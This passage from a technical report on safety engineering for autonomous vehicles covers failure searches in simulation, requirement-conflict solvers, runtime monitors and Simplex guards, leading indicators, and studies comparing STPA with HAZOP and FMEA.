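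The language model broke NNx at the first attempt, but this probably took little understanding, because a smaller model did the same when its prompt gave only numbers for the inputs, with no names. The input that breaks the rule may be an extreme value that random sampling rarely picks. Names helped more in the speed example. With unnamed inputs, the smaller model needed 25 simulations on average and failed once in ten runs. When the prompt included the rule and the words "throttle" and "brake", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. gpt-5-mini matched or beat the best competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements.

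In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in two larger driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, which universities also run on real vehicles. The search works in the same way as with STL robustness, but uses simpler measures, such as the distance to a pedestrian. Their method runs a scenario in a quick, simple simulator if a trained classifier predicts that the result is likely to agree with that of a slow, detailed one (CARLA or BeamNG.tech). Otherwise, it uses the detailed simulator.

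| Scenario | Time per search | Failures found with the detailed simulator alone | Failures found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 3 hours | 76 | 247 |
| Slower car cuts in | 2.5 hours | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 hours | 16 | 44 |

These are averages over six searches, and the researchers confirmed every failure in the detailed simulator. Most of the failures were not necessarily crashes. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, a failure means the car was still moving less than a metre from the pedestrian. Much of the software is also conventional, including FrenetiX, which plans by sampling possible paths. The study is therefore better evidence about how to search efficiently than about how often learned components fail.

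### Finding conflicts without a simulation

Engineers can also learn something from the formulas alone. Two of Waymo's rules, simplified, were "stay while the lights flash" and "move when impeding a priority vehicle":

G (flashing → stay)
G (impeding → ¬stay)

If a bus's lights are flashing and the car is impeding a priority vehicle, the first rule requires the car to stay and the second requires it not to. A solver, which is a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true, can detect that both rules cannot be satisfied in this situation, without using a simulator, a predictor or road testing.

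If engineers ask only whether the two rules can both hold, however, the solver will return yes, because both hold on any drive where the two conditions never occur together. Engineers must add that the conditions can occur together, which they may not have realised.

A stronger check, called realisability, avoids this by testing whether any controller could obey the rules whatever its surroundings do. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of a part that receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it, also as a whole number. The rule is consistent, because an input of 2 can give 1, but no controller can obey it when the input is odd. In the flight control system itself, this check found a clash that both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who turned them into formulas had missed. The solution was an order of precedence,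 the same kind of repair that Waymo described to NHTSA. Thomas's test for commands that are both hazardous and required finds similar clashes in a table of contexts.

When rules allow time to respond, a conflict between them may not show up immediately. If both bus rules give the car one second to respond, then just after both conditions become true, the car has broken neither rule but is bound to break one a second later. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that checks for such situations. Checking a large set of rules all at once is impractical because the number of combinations grows so fast, so the method starts with small groups and adds rules when it finds a possible conflict.

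Even three rules can be hard to check by eye. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an irrigation system. One rule requires a strong flow of water at least once in every window of 31 time steps. Another requires that within ten steps of any strong flow, the flow drops almost to nothing and stays there for 31 steps. A third sets an upper limit to prevent flooding. The paper's solver takes less than a second to find that the rules conflict and identify the first two as the cause. Shortening the dry period by one step would remove the conflict.

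Solvers can also have flaws. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) presents a method that saves time by skipping moments when nothing seems to change, and includes a proof that the method is correct. Zamponi and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later found that the method could skip the moment at which two rules clash and so wrongly accept them.

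### What happens with real sets of requirements

Real requirements come from many people. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes nine case studies in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules for systems such as care robots and drones. The paper's tool found 62 problems, including conflicts and redundant rules. Some conflicts arise only in particular situations. For example, a robot that dresses patients should protect their privacy, but a claustrophobic patient may insist on keeping the curtains open. The tool can also check whether the rules are too weak to prevent a particular harm, but only if someone has described that harm first.

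*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), another study of a dressing robot, links hazard analysis to formulas most directly. It translated 146 requirements from a hazard analysis using FRET, a NASA tool that accepts restricted English and generates logical formulas. Some requirements contained several rules and others duplicated each other, which left 117 distinct requirements. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

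Much of that discussion was about vague words. In one requirement, "in a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds". Detecting possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9, a figure based on the expert's laboratory experience. A robot that missed one possible collision in ten would meet this requirement. Readers can see this from the formula and object to it, but the 0.9 threshold may still be wrong.

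The realisability check then found that one rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, while two others required it to use several means of communication first. It also showed that the requirements left out assumptions about the robot's initial state. But the checker timed out on several groups of rules, and it does not account for probabilities. The researchers also checked each category of requirement separately, so they would have missed a clash between a safety rule and a communication rule. The clash at the school bus was also between rules with different purposes.

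Once engineers find a conflict, they have to decide which rule takes priority. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes "rulebooks" that rank a car's rules and relax the less important ones when the car cannot obey them all. A rulebook might put avoiding collisions first, waiting for a school bus second and keeping out of the way of other vehicles third. This ranking would have prevented the Waymo problem, but it is itself a requirement and may sometimes be wrong, such as when an ambulance is stuck behind the waiting car.

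### Requirements that nobody wrote

Neither falsification nor consistency checking can find a requirement that nobody wrote. If no formula covers school buses, a car that drives past a bus with flashing lights passes every test, and a solver finds no conflict. A broad rule such as "never hit anyone" helps a little, because it covers dangers nobody listed. But it would not have flagged the Waymo cars that passed loading school buses, because they didn't hit anyone.

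ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses this gap by dividing the scenarios a car might meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car stops for a school bus in clear weather, as engineers have confirmed | Area 2: engineers know that the car misses children in thick fog |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would cope with a bus parked on a roundabout, but nobody has checked | Area 3: a new predictor would make a waiting car drive off, and nobody knows |

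The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The areas are a conceptual aid. Engineers cannot measure them because nobody can count the scenarios in area 3.

Much of the work consists of looking for triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction by exposing a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance. For example, low sun behind a bus might hide its flashing lights from a camera. The weakness is always present, but it causes trouble only when the sun is low. Engineers look for these conditions by working forward from known weaknesses of their sensors and algorithms, and backward from hazards, as in STPA.

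When engineers find a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. They can then improve the sensors or software, make the car slow down, or narrow the operational design domain. If a test confirms that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1. To find more scenarios in area 3, they can run randomised or search-based simulations, drive on real roads and study what happens after release.

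Unlike most safety measures, narrowing the domain also removes hazards that nobody has discovered. A company that stops driving in snow no longer needs to know everything that can go wrong in snow. But the car has to detect when it is leaving the domain. The National Academies point out that if the car relies on a learned component to detect fog or snow, that component's mistakes can lead the car to drive in conditions its designers excluded.

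A scenario can also move the wrong way, from area 1 to area 3, as some stops for school buses presumably did when Waymo changed its prediction method. Assigning a scenario to area 1 is therefore valid only for a particular software release.

### Where new scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios, since the crashes really happened and were serious. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. When the software replaced the driver who had started the dangerous sequence, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82 per cent of crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle hit the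 Waymo car from behind.

These results are impressive, but human crashes mostly show how humans fail. Speeding, alcohol and inattention cause many of them. Few police reports would describe a sober driver who stopped for a school bus and then drove on to get out of its way. Crash records are therefore useful for testing whether an automated car avoids human mistakes, but they are little help in finding new mistakes it might introduce.

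Recorded drives contain far more ordinary traffic, along with near misses that nobody reports to the police. Engineers can replay a recording and change it, for example by making a pedestrian step out half a second earlier. However, the other road users in a recording follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but then the test depends on how realistic those reactions are.

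Language models can turn descriptions of dangerous situations into simulations. In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) used one to describe risky scenarios in words and convert them into code for the CARLA driving simulator. The scenarios caused 15 per cent more collisions than those from earlier methods, and cars retrained on them crashed less often. A language model's training data covers many more odd events on the road than any one engineer has read about. The model may be weaker on hazards that nobody has described, including those created by a new planner's design. Scenarios that cause many collisions are not always useful, because some collisions are unavoidable and some scenarios would never happen.

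The National Academies recommend organising scenarios in a catalogue that covers the whole domain and specifies separate data and required accuracy for each scenario. Such a catalogue might be nearly complete for an industrial robot in a fenced cell, but it cannot be for a car in a city, where the question is how much is missing.

### Measuring coverage

One measure of coverage is the share of combinations that engineers have tested. The example of the robotaxi near a school bus had six variables and 324 contexts. About a dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, such as "signals active" with "impeding a priority vehicle". That pair caused the Waymo problem, but these tests could still miss it. If the only test with that pair also has a person in the car's path, the car will stay still for the person and the flaw will stay hidden. Covering every combination of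 three values would expose it, but needs at least 27 tests. All these figures also assume that someone put "impeding a priority vehicle" on the list of variables.

Another measure is how many kinds of failure a search finds. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and compared how many groups each method reached. In the pedestrian scenario, a method that used a learned model to predict some results found 164 failures but only 11 per cent of the groups. A method that used only the detailed simulator found fewer than half as many failures, but they covered 60 per cent of the groups. A search can therefore find many failures by producing slight variations of one weakness, while missing most of the others.

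The combined method found 94 per cent of the groups in that scenario and all of them when a car cut in. These percentages are based only on groups that at least one of the compared methods found. They exclude any kind of failure that all the methods missed, so area 3 could still be large even with 100 per cent coverage.

Statistics can roughly estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose a fleet records 5,000 encounters with school buses and engineers sort them into types, 15 of which have occurred only once. Using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the engineers can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type as 15 / 5,000, or 0.3 per cent. A fleet that meets 1,000 school buses a day should then encounter about three new types a day at first. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it does not show which new types will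 be dangerous.

A similar calculation works for lists that people write. The National Academies suggest having several teams develop requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Suppose one team lists 40 hazardous scenarios and another lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 60 per cent of all scenarios, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The teams listed 46 between them, so about four are missing. This assumes that what one team overlooks is unrelated to what the other overlooks. But engineers with the same training and the same description of the car may overlook the same scenarios, which would make the estimate of missing scenarios too low.

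### From the simulator to the road

Most of these methods rely on simulation, so their value depends on whether a simulated car behaves like a real one. Even two simulators can produce different results for the same scenario. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5 per cent of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for the other, and nearly all of the matches were safe runs. Only 1.7 per cent of scenarios were failures in both simulators, and the simple one reproduced no more than about a quarter of the failures that appeared in the detailed one.

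The simple simulator can still miss failures even when a classifier chooses which simulator to use. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20 per cent failed in the detailed one. The simple simulator gives the car the true position of every obstacle and uses a basic model of how the car moves, so it leaves out perception errors and many effects of real braking.

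Comparisons with real vehicles are rarer because they are slow and expensive. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios in simulation, then repeated some of them on a test track with a real car running Apollo. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The number of track runs was small, but the simulator was clearly useful for choosing which tests to repeat. However, a 7 per cent chance that a "safe" result is wrong would be far too high for approving a car without further tests.

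Learned components add a further difficulty because a network can respond to image details that no person would notice. If simulated fog differs slightly from real fog, a detector may miss children in one but not the other. The National Academies warn of the same mismatch when developers train a network on simulated data, which developers often have to do for events too rare or dangerous to record.

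How much realism a test needs depends on the flaw. To test whether a detector recognises a child in fog, engineers need very realistic images or real fog. But even a crude simulation can reveal that a planner ranks its rules in the wrong order, as long as it includes the situation in which those rules conflict. The test from the STPA example creates that situation by feeding the predictor's incorrect output directly to the planner.

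## Guarding the system in use and watching its assumptions

However well engineers analyse and test a system, some flaws will remain when it goes on the road. A runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the system in use, can reduce the harm by stepping in when the system is about to break a stated limit. The company can also keep checking the assumptions behind its hazard analysis, so that it finds out when one stops being true.

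### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture is designed to keep a system safe even when its main controller is too complex to verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces it with the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after major surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In Simplex, the complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as a backup, and a monitor chooses between the two. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the complex controller's job. For a car, that might mean braking to a stop.

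Sha first explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits where a second controller can keep it stable. The second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

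### When to switch

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can still avoid the hazard from there. The monitor should allow a command only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise it must switch to the simple controller immediately, because the next check may be too late.

Suppose the braking car from the earlier example has a monitor that checks the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second. The simple controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, so at speed v it needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), that is 11.25 metres. But in the tenth of a second before the next check, the complex controller might accelerate at, say, 3 metres per second squared. The car would cover 1.0 metres and reach 10.3 metres per second, and would then need 11.8 metres to stop. The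 monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when the gap falls below 12.8 metres, about 1.5 metres more than the stopping distance at 10 metres per second.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement around neural networks on two real machines. One was a pendulum that a network balanced upright. When a push took it too far from upright, the monitor switched to a conventional controller, and the network took over again only once the pendulum was back near its balance point. Each control cycle had 4 milliseconds to finish, and the slowest one measured took 3.98. Bulusu warns that a delay caused by another task on the same computer can invalidate a proof of stability.

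The other machine was a rover that drove itself down a corridor. Its monitor measured distances with lidar and used no learned software. The monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover approached an obstacle and stopped the rover if the obstacle was very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

They deliberately kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. In a later test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved but still reached the end of the corridor. However, the argument for the small side zones no longer applied, because it relied on the speed limit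 of the controller the monitor was supposed to guard against.

### Where to put the trust

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that safety should rest on simple guards like these and as little as possible on learned components. Testing alone cannot justify high confidence, so engineers also need to understand how a component works, which they can do for a simple guard but not for a large neural network.

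The argument works best where the guard needs no learned components. If a drone has to stay inside a block of airspace, ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect when it is about to leave and turn it back. A car in a city is harder to guard because the guard has to detect people, which usually takes a learned detector. Many proposed guards check the car's planned path against the same model of its surroundings that the planner used, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the guard does too.

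Engineers can give the guard its own, simpler perception, which might treat every solid object as something to avoid by a safety margin, without classifying it. Uber's system in Tempe kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which would not have affected such a guard. Engineers can also fall back on conventional emergency braking, but that covers only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

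Bloomfield and Rushby propose a compromise based on nuclear power stations, which have three layers of control. One system runs the plant efficiently, another keeps it within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a highly assured third system shuts it down. In a car, the layers would be a learned driving system, a separate learned system that handles only safety, and simple emergency braking. Suppose the driving system correctly classifies a cardboard box in the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car violently, so the middle system changes lanes first. Nobody has to trust the middle system completely, since its purpose is to make violent stops rare. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions such as slow traffic or motorways, though the car would then need a reliable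 way to choose the right one.

### When the guard has the wrong specification

The main objection to relying on guards is that a guard also enforces a specification, so a wrong specification produces a wrong guard. In the braking example, suppose the road is wet and the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared. The monitor switches at 12.8 metres, as designed. The car travels 5 metres before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 7.8 metres, and hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. At Moerdijk, the protection system itself trapped the gas that burst the reactor.

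A guard does not catch a flaw when both rest on the same false assumption. If everyone at a plant believes that two chemicals cannot react, nobody will design a shutdown system for that reaction. A guard also does not catch a flaw when nobody has thought of the limit it should enforce.

A guard works much better when its limit is easy to state and measure. A cap on how far MCAS can push the nose down, like the one Boeing added after the 737 MAX crashes, works whether the excessive command comes from a bad sensor, a software error or something nobody anticipated. A guard that stops a robotaxi from moving off beside a school bus with active signals would protect against a wrong forecast, a wrong priority or a wrong answer from a remote assistant, but not if the car failed to detect the signals. Guards are therefore most valuable against known hazards whose causes engineers cannot fully list.

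Engineers can also base the monitor on more pessimistic assumptions than the system it checks. If the monitor were always set for a wet road, it would switch at 19.4 metres instead of 12.8. That would prevent the collision, but the car would brake unnecessarily far more often, and its operators would come under pressure to relax the limit.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors watch the learned component's inputs or internal workings and warn when its output may be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first used position and angle to check that the aircraft was within the operational design domain. The second looked for pictures unlike the training data, for example unusually bright ones.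 The third compared the network's internal values with those it produced when it was right.

On 2,212 simulated pictures, the network made a mistake in 20 per cent. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Share of mistakes caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 19% | 20% | 19% |
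| Signs of model error | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the network's mistakes, but they rejected 41 per cent of the pictures to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the mistakes. The network was still wrong on 18 per cent of the pictures that the monitors accepted. Only the third monitor did much better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which should reject pictures taken outside the aircraft's permitted approach even if the network finds the runway. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they agree that so many rejections would be unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

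They then degraded the pictures. In the thickest artificial fog, the monitor for unfamiliar pictures caught 96 per cent of mistakes but also rejected 94 per cent of correct results. In effect, it switched the system off in fog, which may be the right response if fog is rare. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of pictures, and the same monitor caught only 16 per cent of those mistakes.

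Monitors do better when engineers train them on the mistake that matters. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose image model and gives a warning when the two diverge. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in all pictures, and 84.5 per cent of those in the pictures that the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On unfamiliar kinds of picture, from snow scenes to cartoons and tattoos, the second figure averaged only 34.2 per cent.

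Researchers often compare such monitors by setting each one to catch 95 per cent of anomalies and measuring the percentage of normal inputs that also set it off. A monitor with no information scores about 95 per cent (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026), and a perfect one scores zero. Even a score of 1 per cent can be too high when danger is rare. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation in one minute out of 10,000, and the monitor gives a false warning in 1 per cent of the others. For each real warning, the car would get about 100 false ones, or one every 100 minutes of driving. If every warning made the car stop in traffic, the monitor could create more danger than it removed. Slowing down would be a better response to most warnings.

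A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but this delays real alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each forecast of road users' movements with what happened next. The paper treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between delay and false alarms. At 10 metres per second, waiting one second uses up 10 of the 12.8 metres in the braking example.

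### Estimating risk while driving

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions, so it is too strict most of the time. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose that a system should instead continually estimate how dangerous its surroundings are and how well its own parts are working.

The braking formula shows how the second estimate could be used. If the car can detect pedestrians only up to 15 metres away in mist, it should drive no faster than 12 metres per second (43 km/h), the speed at which 0.5v + v²/16 equals 15. If the road is also wet, the limit falls to about 9 metres per second (33 km/h). When the mist clears, the car can speed up again.

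A common measure of danger from the surroundings is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The measure is easy to calculate but ignores what people may do next. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision. So does a car passing a child standing on the kerb, looking at a ball in the road. Schneider and colleagues want to add models that imitate how people judge such situations, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled which risk factors to include or where to draw the line between safe and unsafe.

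Both estimates depend on perception. A detector that misses a child gives no sign that the child is there, and a car that overestimates visibility in mist will choose a speed that seems justified but is too high.

### Giving each assumption a check

Monitors in the car work over seconds, but many assumptions stop being true over months. At Moerdijk, the catalyst changed and nobody repeated the old test. Leveson suggests that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned of the growing risk.

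Such a check is what Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, calls an assumption-based leading indicator, a warning sign that an assumption behind the system's safety has failed or is weakening. Leveson adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. Companies more often use general measures, such as the number of leaks or overdue repairs, but Leveson doubts that these predict major accidents well. NASA was collecting 600 measures every month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none helped to predict the loss.

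The assumptions come from the hazard analysis. For each one, engineers try to design the system so that the assumption stays true, and prepare a response in case it does not. They also list known future changes, such as a new road layout or a new supplier, that should trigger a new analysis. Then they write down how and when someone will check the assumption and what the company will do if it no longer holds. Here are three indicators for a robotaxi fleet.

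| Assumption | How and when to check it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Under full braking, the cars slow by at least 8 metres per second squared | Record the deceleration in every hard stop, and compare cars, districts and weather each day | Take a weak car out of service. If many cars are affected, lower the figure in the monitor and reduce speeds |
| Remote assistants can tell whether a school bus has active signals | Mix recorded scenes with known answers into their work every week, and review every real answer about a school bus | After one wrong "no", stop using assistants' answers to release cars near school buses |
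| The predictor rarely judges that a car is blocking a school bus with active signals | Count these judgements for each software release, every school day | Stop the release and examine the predictor |

The third indicator can give a warning while the cars are still behaving safely. If the planner ranks its duties correctly, a wrong judgement does no harm, but a rising number of them shows that the planner has become the only protection. The second indicator is slow because, at 20 recorded scenes a week, it would take 15 weeks without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that assistants are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

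Leveson selects assumptions by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is. This produces long lists. As with STPA results, a company would probably need rough estimates of frequency as well as severity to decide which checks matter most.

There is little evidence that the method works. Leveson reports a trial at a drinking-water plant, where a related method produced 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them, and management adopted 14 in all. This shows that experienced people found some of the signs useful, but not that the signs predicted anything.

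Indicators also fail if people adjust them to avoid a warning. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the company turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, and someone raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. Leveson therefore recommends writing down in advance how to respond to a warning, and possibly having people outside the project check the indicators, since they are under less pressure to keep it running.

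### When a model changes

Companies use a procedure called management of change to decide what to analyse again when they alter a system. In conventional equipment, the change might be a new pump. Retraining a learned component should also count as a change, because it may alter the component's behaviour even if the code and the task stay the same. Repeating the whole hazard analysis every few weeks would be impractical, but STPA's four steps help show which parts of it a change affects.

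| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Same task, retrained on new data | Loss scenarios that involve the component's output, tests of every rule that uses that output, confidence thresholds, and any monitor trained on the old version |
| Different outputs or timing | All of the above, plus the control structure and the requirements for the interface |
| New city, season or type of road | All of the above, plus the assumptions about the world and the contexts of each unsafe control action |
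| New authority, such as advice that becomes a command | The whole analysis, starting with the losses |

The monitors are easy to forget when a network is retrained. Dario and colleagues' third monitor stores the range of internal values that one particular network produces when its output is correct. After retraining, the same values may mean something else, so the old monitor could miss mistakes or reject correct outputs.

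A Simplex guard avoids much of this work. Sha points out that the sorting system stays correct with any new sorting program, because its proof assumes nothing about the program. Similarly, a brake monitor that relies only on distance, speed and the road needs no new proof when the planner changes. The rover's side zones would need one, because they relied on the network's top speed.

After the tests, a company can run the new model in the background on ordinary cars, where it makes forecasts but controls nothing. This shows where the new model disagrees with the old one on real roads, but not what would happen if the car acted on the new forecasts, so the next step is to release the model to a few cars.

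Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 school buses a day. The old predictor wrongly judged that the car was blocking the bus in 2 of every 1,000 encounters, and the new one does so in 20. If the company installs the new predictor on 5 per cent of the cars, those cars meet 250 buses in a five-day school week. They would make 5 wrong judgements on average, compared with 0.5 at the old rate. If the company stops the release after three wrong judgements in a week, it has about an 88 per cent chance of catching the problem in the first week. A predictor as good as the old one would trigger this rule in only about 1 per cent of weeks. A threshold based on collisions would probably have missed the problem, since Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus flaw.

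Rare dangers take far more driving to reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to expand deployment in stages. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. If earlier analysis gives 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no faults, the same record supports a further 10n hours. A company could then grow from 1,000 hours to over a million in three stages. Without that prior confidence, it would need ten doublings, each with no better than an even chance of avoiding a failure.

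Engineers can take the faster path for a guard they understand thoroughly, but Bloomfield and Rushby's own argument implies that they cannot take it for the learned component. Koopman objects that gradual expansion exposes the earliest users to the greatest uncertainty, and he accepts gradual expansion only when there is good reason for confidence at the start. Every software release also weakens the earlier record as evidence.

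### Which monitoring is proactive

Monitoring after release is proactive when engineers choose in advance which assumption to watch and can act before anyone is in danger. Counting the predictor's wrong judgements is proactive if the planner keeps the car stopped despite them. Counting citations for passing school buses is reactive about the hazard, because each citation means the hazard has already occurred. It is still proactive about the loss, since it can prevent a death.

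Bloomfield and Rushby describe a useful middle case, in which engineers monitor a safety margin. For example, a car might be required to stay a metre away from pedestrians, so entering that space is a warning even if nobody is hurt. If one car does this often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument for its safety is probably wrong.

Learning from incidents is also valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. Commercial aviation has worked this way for decades. But the model describes what happens after a fault appears, and until then the people near the cars are at risk.

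Engineers cannot set up an indicator for an assumption that nobody has written down. An unexpected event in the field can reveal such an assumption if someone investigates why the event was unexpected, rather than only correcting the behaviour. Leveson recommends asking after every serious incident why the existing indicators gave no warning or, if they did, why nobody acted on it.

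## What comparisons between the methods have found

In published comparisons, STPA has repeatedly found flaws that other methods missed, but the studies are small, STPA's developers took part in several of them, and on some systems it added little. These comparisons don't fully support Leveson and Thomas's stronger claim that in every evaluation so far, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, often in software or where nothing had failed.

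Few studies come close to the ideal comparison, in which independent teams of equal skill would analyse the same design documents for a system whose flaws the organisers know and the teams do not. The organisers would also count false alarms, since a team can find more of the real flaws just by listing more possible ones.

### A fire at a fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison with HAZOP. It concerns a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which combines automatic and human controls.

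A HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience analysed the system before the plant started using it, and independent reviewers checked the team's results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. The plant had a methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides to methane. The team did not identify that the seal gas supply had to shut off when the methanator tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

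An STPA team later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. It had less than half the people and less than half the time that the HAZOP team had. Its members also knew the system less well, though they could ask questions arising from their analysis. They anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant made afterwards. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team gave too little attention to missing logic, missing feedback and conflicting commands.

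This result is impressive. The STPA team didn't know about the fire, so hindsight is an unlikely explanation, though they may have guessed that a system chosen for a test had something wrong with it. But the researchers tested the methods on an accident that the HAZOP had already failed to prevent, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fairer study would also include accidents at plants that had relied on STPA, and test whether a HAZOP team could have anticipated those.

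The study does not seem to have been independent of STPA's developers. Leveson's reference jumbles the authors' names, but they appear to include John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her. Leveson also does not say how many recommendations STPA produced, so readers cannot compare that number with the 436 HAZOP actions or judge how many of the recommendations were useful.

### An experiment with students

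Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided some of these problems by using beginners. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of possible collisions. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

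| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

These are averages over the three systems. The researchers calculated the first column by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, so either no two groups reported the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The second seems much more likely, since any group studying train doors should notice that they must not open while the train is moving. The column therefore measures how many requirements each group wrote, not what each method missed, and a group could raise its score by splitting one requirement into two.

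The share of types is a better measure of breadth. However, the researchers based their list of types partly on Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

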